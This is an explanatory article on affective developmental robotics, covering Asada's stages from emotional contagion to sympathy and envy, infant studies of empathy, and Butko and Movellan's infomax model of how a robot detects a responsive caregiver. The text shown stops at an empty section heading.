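# Affective developmental robotics and the attempt to grow artificial empathy

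## What affective developmental robotics is and where it came from

In affective developmental robotics, researchers build robots to understand and reproduce the way emotion and empathy develop in children. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University and a co-founder of the robot football competition RoboCup, named the field in 2014. It is part of developmental robotics, a wider field in which researchers build a learning machine with a body, give it a few innate drives or reflexes, place it in surroundings that may include a caregiver, and watch how its behaviour develops, rather than programming it for a particular task.

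An early simulation illustrates the method, although it contains no emotion. *Cognitive Developmental Robotics* (Asada, Hosoda and colleagues, 2009) describes a virtual human fetus that Kuniyoshi and Sangawa built in 2006. Its 19 body segments matched those of an average fetus in size and mass, and it floated in liquid inside an elastic wall. The modellers wired in a stretch reflex and a set of oscillating neurons, each connected to a single muscle, but left out any circuit that would make the muscles work together. Connections in the simulated cortex began at random strengths and changed with activity. The model still developed coordinated whole-body movements, and a newborn version rolled over and made crawling-like motions. Asada hopes empathy can develop in the same way, with little built in and the rest coming from the body and the people around it.

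For much of the later twentieth century, cognitive science treated thinking as a program that manipulates symbols and the body as a device that carries out its commands. In *Developmental robotics*, Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) trace the field to researchers who rejected this view. In 1982 the psychologist Masao Toda proposed that his colleagues study simple but complete creatures, able to fend for themselves, instead of isolated mental skills. In 1984 Valentino Braitenberg argued that it is easier to build a mechanism and see how it behaves than to work out a mechanism from its behaviour. This approach extended easily to development, since a child also starts simple and becomes more complex.

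### Two aims that can come apart

Lungarella and his co-authors call the approach "two-pronged". Scientists who study children can test a theory by building it into a robot, and they can deliberately damage the robot's senses or nervous system, which is not permitted with children. Engineers hope that borrowing from infancy will make their robots more autonomous, adaptable and sociable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still describes the field in terms of these two uses. It treats infancy as a source of mechanisms that engineers can use without reproducing its timetable.

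A result can serve one aim without serving the other. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) had a simulated infant learn to roll from its back onto its front. It rolled better and faster at older ages, in line with reports on real infants. This result is relevant to how a growing body shapes motor development, but it is of little use to a designer of companion robots.

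A robot from Kyoto University is the reverse case. In *Closing the Affective Loop*, Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026) gave the Misty II robot a system that tracks emotion in a speaker's words and face, estimates an emotional state for the robot as listener, and passes both to a large language model, which writes a short spoken reply. In their analysis of the logs, the system did better on emotional alignment between speaker and robot and on the speaker's recovery from distress, though they call the results preliminary. However well such a robot comforts people, it is not a model of how an infant comes to share a feeling, because nothing in it developed the way an infant does.

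The evidence has to match the claim, so a claim about development needs a comparison with infants, and a claim about getting on with people needs evidence from people who have met the robot and, preferably, a competing robot for comparison.

### From cognitive to affective

The line of research that leads to artificial empathy starts with Asada, MacDorman and colleagues (2001). In *Cognitive developmental robotics as a new paradigm*, they proposed that the designer should build a structure inside the robot that can develop itself, and arrange the environment so that the robot gradually adapts to harder tasks. Other agents are part of that environment, and how they respond to the robot is crucial. Simulations have been slow to include this social side. In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) still find that simulators commonly model the infant in isolation.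 They add a caregiver that replays recorded episodes of holding and soothing.

Asada had the means to pursue the programme on a large scale. His lecture slides, *Artificial Empathy* (2015), list a national research project that he directed from 2005 to 2011 and a second major grant from 2012 to 2017. Most of the Osaka work on empathy falls in those years.

In the 2009 survey, empathy is one topic among many, after joint attention and before language. The survey already contains the objection that motivated the later work. Human-like robots of the time could show distinct facial expressions, but their designers had fixed in advance which expression went with which situation. The robots could not adapt to situations the designers had not specified, or change their internal state (the variables that represent a robot's emotion or bodily condition) in response to a user's face. Asada and colleagues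 argued that copying the user's face would not be enough either, because empathy requires the other's expression to evoke the same state inside the robot.

Asada, Nagai and Ishihara (2012), in *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?*, turned this objection into a research programme. Their examples were two respected robots from Waseda University. WAMOEBA tied its emotional expressions to self-preservation, using sensors that monitored its own condition and a set of artificial hormone levels. WE-4RII, a humanoid with a very expressive face and upper body, ran on a model of mental dynamics with built-in needs. Asada and his colleagues admired both robots for linking emotion to something the robot needed. But the designers had specified almost everything the robots did, so that "little space is left for robots to learn". The paper proposed specifying as little as possible and leaving the rest to learning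 with other people.

This complaint combines two claims. The first, which an experiment can check, is that a designed robot will fail in situations its designer did not foresee. The second is that such a robot does not share anyone's emotion, even when its expression is appropriate. A longer list of rules might resolve the first problem without resolving the second.

The name came two years later, when Asada's 2014 workshop paper *Affective Developmental Robotics* relabelled the emotional part of cognitive developmental robotics. He said he expected it to outgrow its parent field. He gave a fuller account in the journal article *Towards Artificial Empathy* (online November 2014, in print 2015). The article combines the two aims in one goal, to understand human affective development in a way that would also show how to design humanoids "symbiotic and empathic with us". Asada acknowledged that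 no computational model yet explained the whole development he described. In 2015 he published a companion article on emotional contagion and on emotional and cognitive empathy.

### What a child may do when another child cries

In the journal article, Asada dropped the 2012 definitions as imprecise and took new ones from a review of the neuroscience of empathy by Gonzalez-Liencres and colleagues. The new definitions distinguish between responses that people tend to group together in everyday speech. Suppose a small girl in a nursery hears a boy begin to cry.

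She may simply start crying too. In this response, called emotional contagion, she automatically comes to share his emotion without knowing whose it is or what caused it. Animals with much simpler minds may do something similar. Asada cites an experiment in which one mouse watched another receive electric shocks that came with a tone. The watching mouse later froze at the tone, although it had never been shocked. Asada says only that this might be a sign of contagion. His caution is reasonable, since the mouse could also have learned by watching that the tone meant danger.

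If the girl is upset and also knows that the distress began with the boy, she has emotional empathy. This requires a self-other distinction, the ability to separate one's own actions, sensations and feelings from those of others.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks by taking their perspective. Suppose a boy is crying because his mother has just left the room, and he does not know that she will be back in a minute. A girl who knows this has to set that knowledge aside to understand why he is crying. On the definition used here, she could do this without sharing his distress. Asada, by contrast, generally treats cognitive empathy, like emotional empathy, as a state that matches the other person's, though he allows that its later forms need not match.

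Sympathy is a response that differs from the other person's state, as when the boy is frightened and the girl feels concern for him. According to Asada, she needs some control over her own emotion to perceive his fear without becoming frightened herself. He expects the four responses to develop in roughly this order as a child learns to tell self from other.

Brain injuries provide some evidence that emotional and cognitive empathy are separate. In a 2009 study that Asada relies on, Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, did poorly at cognitive empathy. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, had trouble with emotional empathy and with recognising emotions. A robot might likewise have one ability without the other, so a test of one would be weak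 evidence of the other.

The older papers use some of these terms differently. In 2012 Asada and colleagues gave the example of a doctor who can infer a patient's distress and treat it, but who struggles to operate on her own son or daughter because she directly shares the child's feelings. They called the inference "empathy" and the sharing "sympathy". In the terms above, those are cognitive and emotional empathy. The "artificial sympathy" of their title is a robot that shares feelings, but it doesn't have to be concerned about anyone.

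### Four ideas behind the robots

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. Designers usually give later rewards less weight, so the machine maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as the kind of machine learning closest to development, because the agent learns while it is still discovering its environment.

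The reward often comes from the task, as when an agent earns a point for reaching a toy. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself, for example from how new a sight is or how much its predictions have improved. Asada remarked in 2014 that hardly anyone had studied how intrinsic motivation relates to empathy, and listed it among the key issues for future work.

Prediction error is the difference between what a machine senses and what it predicted it would sense. If the prediction is x̂ and the reading is x, the error is x − x̂. A robot can reduce the error by improving its prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. The error also carries information about the world. The 2001 paper already proposed that a robot that knows how its own movements change what it sees could detect other things from the pattern of its prediction errors.

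Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform the same action. Researchers found them in macaques in the 1990s, and Asada took them as evidence that the brain directly matches actions it sees to actions it performs, a process that could convey emotion as well as movement. Researchers dispute what these cells do in humans. The 2012 paper warned against "undue expectations" of the mirror system and cited Gregory Hickok's critique of the theory that mirror neurons explain how we understand actions.

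### Grown or specified

Growing empathy and specifying it differ in degree. Asada's main example of learned empathy is a robot that Watanabe, Ogino and Asada described in 2007. Its designers drew on psychological studies to define the space of possible emotions and the facial expressions in advance, and the robot learned the link between a caregiver's face and its own internal state. A fair comparison therefore has to distinguish what a robot learned from what its designers specified.

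Language models have complicated the contrast further. Nobody writes their replies by hand, and Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, say the models have learned from vast amounts of text to give responses that fit the context and sound empathic. This greatly weakens the charge of narrowness, at least for conversation. The charge still applies to robot bodies, and *Beyond Tasks* (2026) argues for building emotional expression into learned behaviour instead of adding it as separate scripted animations. The charge about sharing also remains. Lim and Yalçin observe that both the older designed systems and the language models deal with how empathy looks and sounds, and leave open whether anything is felt.

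They suggest that how a robot acquired its empathy may matter in itself. A theme park can copy a castle's towers, they write, but the copy would be more convincing if craftsmen had built it by the old methods. Similarly, a robot that learned about distress through its own low battery and its dealings with caregivers might seem more authentic to people than one that looks up the right response. People may well judge the robot this way, but that gives no reason to expect it to act any differently, and users told a moving story about its upbringing may be responding to the story rather than to the robot.

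A difference in behaviour would be stronger evidence. A robot that grew its empathy would have to act differently from one whose designer skipped the upbringing and wrote a concern for others' welfare into the reward from the start. The difference might appear with strangers, in situations that no designer foresaw, or when helping someone puts the robot at a disadvantage.

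## The proposed stages from emotional contagion to sympathy

Asada borrowed his order for the stages of artificial empathy from the study of animals. In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), the primatologist Frans de Waal compared empathy to a Russian doll, with simple responses inside and more complex ones around them.

The central process is what de Waal calls the perception-action mechanism. When one animal attends to another's state, its brain automatically activates its own representations of similar states. This produces emotional contagion, as when a whole flock takes off because one bird is frightened.

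The middle layer is sympathetic concern, and de Waal's best evidence for it is consolation. After a fight between chimpanzees, a bystander may walk over to the loser and put an arm around it. De Waal and his colleagues recorded hundreds of these cases. Bystanders went to victims more often than to aggressors, and more often to victims of serious attacks than of mild ones. Observations made with the same method showed no consolation in monkeys, and other researchers found that macaque mothers do not even comfort their own young after a fight. When an infant rhesus monkey screams after a punishment, other infants may pile on top of it, but de Waal thinks they do this to calm themselves.

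The outer layer combines perspective-taking with shared feeling, which lets an animal fit its help to another's particular need. For example, when a young orangutan cannot cross between two trees, its mother will sway her own tree towards it and make a bridge with her body.

Each successive outer layer needs a sharper self-other distinction, but on de Waal's account the outer layers stay connected to the core. Without shared feeling, he writes, perspective-taking "could just as easily lead to torture as to helping". Some experimental evidence supports this connection. In a 2017 review quoted in MindBlog (2017), de Waal and Preston report that anti-anxiety drugs suppress both consolation and spontaneous helping in mammals. This would be expected if helpers act because they have caught the other's distress, although the drugs might weaken other motives too.

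Asada turned de Waal's Russian doll model upside down so that it could be read as a timeline, and combined it with definitions from neuroscience. This changed the order of the stages. De Waal puts sympathetic concern before perspective-taking, whereas Asada puts sympathy after cognitive empathy. Part of the difference is terminology, since de Waal's sympathetic concern already includes some grasp of why the other is upset. But the order would matter to an engineer, because only a robot built on de Waal's plan could be concerned about a crying child before it could take the child's point of view.

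### Three stages of the self

Asada links the growth of empathy to the growth of the self, and his account of the self partly follows the psychologist Ulric Neisser. He describes three stages, which he says merge into one another. In each stage, the agent (a child or a robot) falls into rhythm with something outside itself, which he calls synchronization.

An infant first synchronizes with objects by banging, knocking and reaching. If the infant and the object both move rhythmically, the phase difference between them is zero when they are exactly in step. This contact gives the infant what Asada calls an ecological self, a first sense of itself as a body among things. The infant has no explicit idea of other people yet, even though a caregiver may be playing with it.

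The interpersonal self develops with the caregiver, who does most of the synchronizing at first. The infant takes her actions for its own, partly because its senses and movements are still immature. Yukie Nagai and colleagues built this idea into a robot. As the infant matures and the caregiver helps less, it starts to tell her actions from its own. The two can then take turns, for example by passing a ball back and forth. The phase difference is now 180 degrees, because one acts while the other waits. The infant has to hold back its own movement while it waits, so this stage requires inhibition as well as synchronization. Asada places emotional contagion, both kinds of empathy and the first sympathy in the stage of the interpersonal self.

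The social self requires a child to learn to switch roles, such as from thrower to catcher, and to turn from one person to another when the first leaves or the second is more interesting. The same ability to switch lets the child pretend, by talking into an imaginary phone or eating imaginary food.

It would be wrong to read this as a finished mechanism, and two gaps are easy to see.

Synchronization has a clear meaning for two drummers, because their phase difference can be measured, but two people can both be sad without their sadness rising and falling in rhythm. Holding back a throw also differs from holding back fear, and Asada does not show that learning one teaches a child the other.

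It is also unclear how much the designer has to supply. Asada writes that inhibition "is added" for turn-taking, and then that such substructures "are not added but expected to emerge from previous stages". Only a robot that develops inhibition through turn-taking, without a programmer switching it on at the right moment, would support the claim that empathy can grow.

### Seven points, ending in envy

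Asada marks seven points across the three stages. At point 1, the agent does not distinguish itself from others, so it does not recognize another's distress as someone else's. Up to point 4, self and other separate while their emotions still match. Asada assigns these four points jointly to emotional contagion, emotional empathy and cognitive empathy, and does not describe points 2 and 3 individually.

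He suggests that a robot could acquire perspective-taking, which cognitive empathy requires, through reinforcement learning. The robot first learns a value for each situation, which rises as it nears a goal. When it watches someone else, it can estimate how the value changes from that person's position. Two views of a reach for a ball look quite different, but if the value rises in the same way in both, the robot can treat them as the same action. In work by Yasutake Takahashi and colleagues (2010), an observer recognised a demonstrator's behaviour this way, without reconstructing its exact path in space. The method recognises goals, and a robot would need more than this to recognise an emotion such as grief.

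At point 5, the agent understands the other's emotion but inhibits the matching emotion in itself and feels something different, which gives sympathy or compassion. At point 6, it divides itself in two so that one part can observe the other. Asada's example is sad music, which listeners can enjoy while perceiving it as sad. At point 7, the division is between groups. Members of the agent's own group share emotions with one another but not with outsiders, and hostility may follow if the groups compete. The agent can now envy a rival's success and take pleasure in a rival's misfortune (schadenfreude).

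The article's numbering is inconsistent. In a later passage, emotion control takes the agent "from 3 to 4", but the step described, from sharing an emotion to feeling a different one, runs from 4 to 5. The passage probably kept the numbering from Asada's 2014 workshop paper, which had only six points, with empathy at 3 and sympathy at 4. The article places Nagai's robot between points 2 and 3, as the workshop paper did, so that placement may be out of date too.

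The abstract of a companion article, Asada (2014), also describes a development from emotional contagion to envy and schadenfreude. In both emotions, the agent first picks up the other's feeling and then replaces it with the opposite one, depending on whether the other belongs to its group. Sympathy also requires the agent to perceive the other's feeling, keep it apart from its own and respond with a different one. Asada says that envy and schadenfreude require more powerful control of emotion than sympathy does.

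By this measure, a robot that gloats over a stranger's failure could be more developed than one that comforts him. De Waal worried about perspective-taking without feeling, but Asada's agent can become hostile even though it can still share others' feelings. Whether it does depends on whom it counts as part of its group, and the model does not explain how to widen that group.

### When infants begin to care

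The psychologist Martin Hoffman proposed a similar order for children. In his theory, a baby in its first year becomes upset when another cries, but cannot tell whose distress it is feeling. Towards the middle of the second year, the child begins to see itself as a separate person, and its distress can turn into concern. Psychologists often test for this self-awareness by secretly putting a red mark on a child's nose and checking whether the child touches its own nose when it looks in a mirror.

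In *Concern for Others in the First Year of Life* (2013), Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues challenged the assumptions behind this view: that young infants cannot distinguish self from other, cannot feel concern, and become upset because they mistake another's distress for their own. They argued that concern needs only an implicit sense of being separate from others, which even newborns seem to have. Whether an infant shows concern or distress would then depend on how well it can calm itself.

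Early evidence came from small samples. Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler (2011), in *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, observed 37 infants and found modest signs of empathy before the first birthday, which increased gradually afterwards. Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, later visited 165 Israeli infants at home at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. An experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, the mother pretended to hurt her finger, and the infant watched a video of another baby crying. Coders rated the infant's concern from 0 to 3 based on face, voice and posture.

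They found concern in infants from 3 months of age. It was moderately consistent across situations and ages, and it grew only a little, while helping and comforting increased rapidly in the second year. Infants who showed more empathy at 3 to 6 months also made more attempts to help at 18 months. If the coders interpreted the infants' behaviour correctly, children can show concern before they can recognise themselves.

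But a furrowed brow can mean surprise as well as concern. *When do children begin to care for others?* (Paulus, Becher and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a comparison in which the experimenter laughed loudly for a minute. The study followed 127 infants from 6 to 18 months and used a similar rating scale. At 6 months the average concern score was 0.32 when the experimenter cried and 0.15 when she laughed. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores were close to the bottom of the scale. At 18 months the scores were about 1.2 for crying and 0.1 for laughter, calculated by adding up the changes reported in the paper.

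Two further results suggest that concern starts later. At 6 months, infants who scored higher on concern also showed more distress themselves, which suggests that the scale partly measured contagion. And until 18 months, infants' concern for their mother did not predict their concern for the experimenter, although Davidov and colleagues had reported consistency between the two. Paulus and colleagues conclude that real concern emerges gradually in the second year. This is compatible with early reactions predicting later helping, since infants who react more strongly to others' feelings may later develop more concern.

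The laughing comparison makes this the stronger evidence on timing. It does not rule out faint concern at 6 months, because a baby that age has few ways to show it. The study gives little support to Hoffman's proposed mechanism. Children who passed the mirror test showed no more concern for the experimenter than those who failed. They showed slightly more for their mothers, but the result was significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction.

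Even contagion, the starting point, is disputed. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which Hoffman took as an early form of empathy. In 2017 Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf questioned whether infants experience emotional contagion at all, since a cry is also an unpleasant noise. Newborns do cry more at other babies' cries than at equally loud unpleasant sounds, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. However, in a 2019 experiment described by Paulus and colleagues, Ruffman's group showed videos to two-year-olds and found that the balance of happiness and sadness in their reactions did not differ between crying babies and white noise. This result cannot settle what newborns feel, because it concerns toddlers, but it shows how easily a reaction to sound can be mistaken for a shared emotion.

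A gradual start is consistent with Asada's account, because his stages merge. The position of cognitive empathy is harder to defend. He cites a study by Moll and Tomasello in which children understood at 24 months, but not at 18 months, that another person may see something different from what they see. Paulus and colleagues found clear concern by 18 months. Concern therefore seems to come before even this simple kind of perspective-taking, as in de Waal's Russian doll model. Asada could reply that understanding what someone sees is different from understanding what they feel. His conclusion also describes two paths, one from contagion through emotional empathy to sympathy and another from cognitive empathy to compassion, which would fit the infant findings better than a single sequence.

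### From the history of species to the growth of a child

De Waal orders the abilities in his doll model mainly by when they evolved, so Asada needs a reason to expect children to acquire them in the same order. He says that the order holds for development "if 'ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny'", the nineteenth-century idea that a growing individual repeats the evolutionary history of its species. Biologists no longer accept this as a general law. Asada seems to have had doubts too, since a 2015 slide is headed "Developmental (Evolutionary?) Pathway of Empathy".

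De Waal offers a better argument. If advanced empathy depends on a sense of self, the two should appear together, both as children develop and across species. In children, the link between mirror recognition and empathy remained after researchers controlled for age. Among animals, apes, dolphins and elephants recognise themselves in mirrors, and observers have described striking cases of them helping one another. Monkeys show neither ability convincingly. De Waal admits that much of the evidence for this kind of helping is anecdotal.

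This argument applies only where one ability depends on another, so it gives no reason to expect envy to develop after sympathy just because envy evolved later. The dependence may also be looser than de Waal supposed. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Prosocial Primates*, the abstract of a talk by de Waal, the higher forms of empathy need a sharp self-other distinction, which only humans over the age of two, apes, dolphins and elephants have. If Paulus and colleagues are right, two seems too late an age for concern to appear in children. De Waal also describes a 1984 study in which family members pretended to be sad or in pain. Pets responded much as one-year-olds did, and some put their heads in the person's lap, although dogs and cats are not among the animals he credits with mirror recognition. Comforting someone may take only a modest self-other distinction, or the pets may have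 wanted comfort themselves.

Evidence from brain injuries also conflicts with a strictly nested doll model, in which damage to an inner layer should damage the layers around it. Shamay-Tsoory's patients could lose emotional empathy but keep cognitive empathy. In his 2015 slides, Asada concluded that the two were neither simply nested nor completely separate. He suggested, with a question mark, that they might begin nested and separate as a child develops.

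### How much of the sequence anyone has built

Asada wrote that no computational model covered the whole sequence, but there was work on parts of it, including the simulated fetus, Nagai's robot, which learned to imitate, and Watanabe's robot, which Asada places between emotional contagion and emotional empathy. For sympathy and later stages, he names brain regions that might be involved, but no robot that had reached those stages.

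Asada's later work does not appear to include a model of the full sequence. CiNet's profile of him, *Minoru Asada*, lists selected publications up to 2023, including papers on artificial pain and morality (2019), autonomy (2020), and imitation and mirror systems (2022). No title on the list refers to such a model, but the list is selective, so one may exist elsewhere.

A working model would make Asada's proposal much easier to test. Researchers could remove inhibition from a trained robot and see whether it still caught others' distress but no longer responded with concern. They could also train one robot in Asada's order and another with every ability available from the start. If both ended up treating people the same way, robot designers would not need to follow the order, even if it describes how children develop.

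## Detecting who responds: contingency and information seeking

Before a robot can learn empathy from a caregiver, it has to identify one. Many things around it move and make noise, but only some do so because of what the robot has just done. Psychologists call this dependence contingency, and some think infants use it to pick out people.

The idea goes back to a 1972 experiment by the psychologist John Watson. He hung mobiles above the cribs of 2-month-olds. Some babies could turn their mobile by moving their heads, while others had mobiles that moved regardless of what they did. *Detecting contingencies* (Butko and Movellan, 2010) reports that the first group had learned to work the mobile after four daily ten-minute sessions and about 200 responses each. By then these babies were also smiling and cooing at it. Watson proposed that infants identify caregivers by their responsiveness. But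 a baby may also smile because it enjoys making something happen, so the smiles alone do not show that it took the mobile for a person.

In 1986 Watson and Javier Movellan tried a similar experiment on 10-month-olds with a robot whose head was a rectangular box with geometric patterns on its sides. It could make sounds, flash lights and turn left or right. For one group of infants, the robot responded to what they did. Movellan (2005), in *Infomax Control as a Model of Real Time Behavior*, explains that for each infant in the second group, the experimenters replayed the lights, sounds and turns the robot had produced for an infant in the first. Both groups therefore got the same stimulation, but the robot responded only to the first group. Infants in that group vocalized five times as much as those in the second, and they looked where the robot turned.

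Movellan was most struck by a boy he called Baby-9. The boy called to the robot, fell silent for several seconds as if waiting for an answer, and called again. Most people who watch the video say he was testing the robot and knew by his third or fourth call, about 25 seconds in, that it was responding. Movellan wanted to know whether calling and then waiting was a good way to find out if the robot was responding.

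### A baby with one bit of hearing

Butko and Movellan modeled the infant as a robot with only a loudspeaker and a microphone. Every 0.8 seconds, the robot either calls or stays quiet, and the microphone registers either sound or no sound. The robot has to infer a hidden variable, S, which is 1 if a responsive agent is present and 0 if not.

A timer counts the steps since the robot last called, and this divides time into three periods. Immediately after a call, the microphone picks up the robot's own voice (self-feedback). The response period runs from 0.8 to 2.4 seconds after the call, when a person would be likely to answer. Everything later is background, which might include traffic or people talking to each other. The activity rate, which is the probability that the microphone registers sound in a given step, is K₁ for self-feedback, K₂ for the response period and K₃ for the background.

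The rates K₂ and K₃ are equal if nobody is responding, because the response period then contains only background noise, but they can differ if someone is. The model therefore detects a caregiver by comparing how noisy the world is shortly after a call with how noisy it is the rest of the time. It tests only for a difference, so a room that regularly fell quiet for two seconds after each call would also count as responsive.

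The robot does not know the rates in advance. It begins by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and counts the steps with and without sound in each period. Suppose the response periods so far contain p₂ steps with sound and q₂ without, and the background periods contain p₃ and q₃. The evidence for a responsive agent is the ratio

L = [B(p₂, q₂) × B(p₃, q₃)] / B(p₂ + p₃, q₂ + q₃), where B(p, q) = p! q! / (p + q + 1)!

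The numerator is the probability of the observed sounds if the two periods have separate rates, and the denominator is their probability if they share one. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the prior odds that someone is there by L to get the new odds. The self-feedback counts cancel because the robot hears its own voice whether or not anyone is there.

What makes this a theory of behaviour is the reward. Butko and Movellan measured the robot's uncertainty by its entropy, which for a probability p that someone is there is

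H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the robot is most uncertain, and about 0.08 bits at 0.99 or 0.01. The reward at each step is the negative entropy, −H, and rewards add up over time, so the robot maximizes its total by reducing its uncertainty quickly. Infomax control means choosing actions to gain as much information as possible about a question of interest. The reward is intrinsic because it depends only on the robot's uncertainty.

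A simplified example, with invented rates that the robot already knows, shows the size of the effect. Suppose it hears a reply after a call with probability 0.6 if someone is there and 0.1 if not, and it starts at 50 percent. After one reply, the probability that someone is there is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86,

and entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.59. If the robot hears nothing, the probability falls to about 0.31 and entropy only to 0.89, because even a responsive person often fails to answer. The robot can expect a reply 35 percent of the time, so a call leaves it with about 0.79 bits on average, a gain of 0.21.

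### Why it pays to wait

If the rates were known, this robot would learn nothing by staying silent, and it should call again as soon as each response period ended. In the full model, it also has to learn how noisy the background is, because a sound after a call is weak evidence of a reply if the microphone would have registered sound anyway. It can measure that background noise only by staying quiet.

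Butko and Movellan found the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the session to find the best action in every possible situation. The result was a huge lookup table, but a simple rule reproduced 98.5 percent of its choices. The robot calls only if the response period has ended and

Var(K₂)/n₂ > 9 × Var(K₃)/n₃,

where Var is the remaining uncertainty about a rate and n is the number of steps spent observing it. Each side roughly indicates how much the robot could still learn from one more observation. While the robot is quiet, n₃ grows and the right-hand side shrinks, until calling becomes the better use of its time.

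The factor of 9 probably arises because calling temporarily limits what the robot can learn. The robot learns nothing while it hears itself, and for the next few steps it can learn only about replies. If it stays quiet, it loses nothing and can still call later. A robot that looked only one step ahead would never call, since silence always offers a little information immediately. Turn-taking emerges from planning further ahead, without anyone having programmed it as a social rule.

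According to Movellan, unexpected background noise also makes the controller wait longer between calls, while unexpected activity in the response period makes it call more often.

### How well this fits a baby

The researchers then gave the simulated robot a partner that answered every call, and compared the robot's calls with Baby-9's in the 43 seconds of video. The controller called six times and Baby-9 seven, at average intervals of 5.92 and 5.83 seconds respectively.

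The match with Baby-9 is more impressive because Movellan did not tune the model to produce it. In *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, he says he chose the timing values to reflect how people respond, using 150 trials in which four people aged 4 to 35 answered a machine's sounds.

Even so, the evidence is thin, because it comes from one infant, whom Movellan singled out for his striking behaviour. Baby-9's six intervals ranged from 3.56 to 10.32 seconds, and a robot that called every six seconds would match their average too. The 2005 report also says that most infants in the experiment did not behave optimally and seemed apprehensive at first, a caveat the 2010 article leaves out. The model shows that Baby-9's timing was sensible for someone trying to find out whether the robot was responsive, but not that infants in general time their calls this way, or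 that Baby-9 did so for this reason.

It is more informative about how quickly Baby-9 could have known. Movellan set the starting probability of a responsive agent at only 1 percent, so that the robot would need strong evidence. The estimate still passed 50 percent at the fourth reply, about 30 seconds in. With the known rates in the example above, it would have passed 50 percent at the third. A few well-timed replies are enough, so it is possible that Baby-9 knew within half a minute, as some people think.

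### Learning when to call

Watson's 2-month-olds needed about 200 responses, while Baby-9 needed only a handful. Butko and Movellan asked whether practice could explain the improvement. They trained a controller by temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent updates its estimate of how good a situation is based on what happens next. They allowed it 60,000 calls, their estimate of how many an infant makes in ten months, at 200 a day.

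This was enough for a controller that planned over about 10 seconds. Longer plans took many more calls to learn, 230,000 for a horizon of 16 steps (about 13 seconds) and 700,000 for 20 steps. The learned 10-second controller, with 6.5 seconds of memory and 3.5 seconds of foresight, still performed at more than 99.5 percent of the level of the best controller with a 50-step horizon.

However, the learner's designers gave it the three periods, the rule for updating its estimate and the resulting predictions of what it would hear next. It learned when to call, but it did not have to discover that people tend to answer within a couple of seconds. How infants discover this is a large part of what a theory of development needs to explain, but Movellan had set the problem aside in 2005 by assuming that they have solved it "one way or another" by ten months.

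Some evidence suggests that brains treat information as a reward. Butko and Movellan cite a 2009 study by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, which found that neurons that signal expected food or water also signal expected information. This finding makes the model's use of information as a reward more plausible, but not its exact method of calculating that reward.

Movellan also put the controller on RobovieM, a 29-centimetre-tall humanoid that adopted an attentive posture when its estimate was high and a bored one when it was low. In an ordinary office, the robot detected within three or four calls whether someone was responding, and noticed within seconds when a person turned away to talk to somebody else. At a very noisy conference, people had to speak loudly and stand close. These results come from demonstrations, and Movellan acknowledged that he had no quantitative evaluation, so nobody knows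 how often the robot was wrong or whether a simpler rule would have done as well.

People meeting the robot for the first time tended to say hello, but its model only accounted for replies, so the robot treated the greeting as extra background noise and went quiet. *A Barebones Communicative Robot Based on Social Contingency and Infomax Control* (Tanaka and Movellan, 2008) proposed a version for people who speak first and who come and go. This version learns a hidden Markov model, in which unobserved states, such as a person being present or absent, change over time and affect what the robot hears. The robot also estimates whether the person thinks it is responsive. This is a small step towards representing another's point of view, but the robot does not represent the person's feelings. The two-page paper gives only preliminary, qualitative results.

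### From an answering voice to a face

Finding a responsive agent by sound could help a robot learn what such agents look like. Butko tested this with Ian Fasel and Movellan in a then-unpublished chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Active Perception* (2010). They put a camera, a microphone and a speaker in a baby doll called Beverly. They told nine members of their laboratory that the doll would make excited noises if it thought someone was responding, then had them play with it.

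The labels came from the contingency detector. When the microphone registered a sound and the estimated probability of a responsive agent was above 97.5 percent, the robot saved the camera image as "contingent"; if the probability was below 2.5 percent, it saved the image as "not contingent". Nobody told the robot which images contained people or where in the image to look.

In 88 minutes, Beverly collected 3,701 images. The researchers trained a vision system on samples of at most 224 of them, 32 contingent and 192 not, and tested it on the rest. Given one image with a person and one without, the system scored the image with the person higher 94.3 percent of the time. It was worse at distinguishing images with a face from images without one (86.1 percent), partly because images that showed a body but no face counted as "without". Beverly had learned what tends to be in view when something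 responds, which includes bodies as well as faces.

Butko says that the vision system surpassed the detector that trained it, because the detector's labels disagreed with a human coder about whether a person was present in 7.3 percent of images, while the vision system erred in only 5.7 percent of its choices. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an error rate on single images and the second is an error rate on pairs. Still, the system learned a lot from labels that were often wrong.

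The experiment was also meant to inform a debate about why newborns, within an hour of birth, turn towards a drawing of a face more than towards a scrambled one. Many psychologists think this preference is innate. For some image sizes and amounts of training, Beverly's system ranked the drawings in the same order as newborns do, although it had never seen a drawing. This weakens the argument that nobody could learn such a preference so fast, but it does not show that newborns learn it. Butko argues that there is enough information for such learning to be possible, but leaves open whether infants could learn that quickly from what they encounter in their first few minutes.

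Two other points limit how much of the system's success can be credited to contingency. On photographs of strangers in unfamiliar places, the system scored over 80 percent after only eight contingent images, then got worse with more training as it specialised in the people and rooms it knew. Butko also thinks that any cue that picked out people better than chance, such as "things that move me", would have worked equally well as a training signal.

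### Following a gaze

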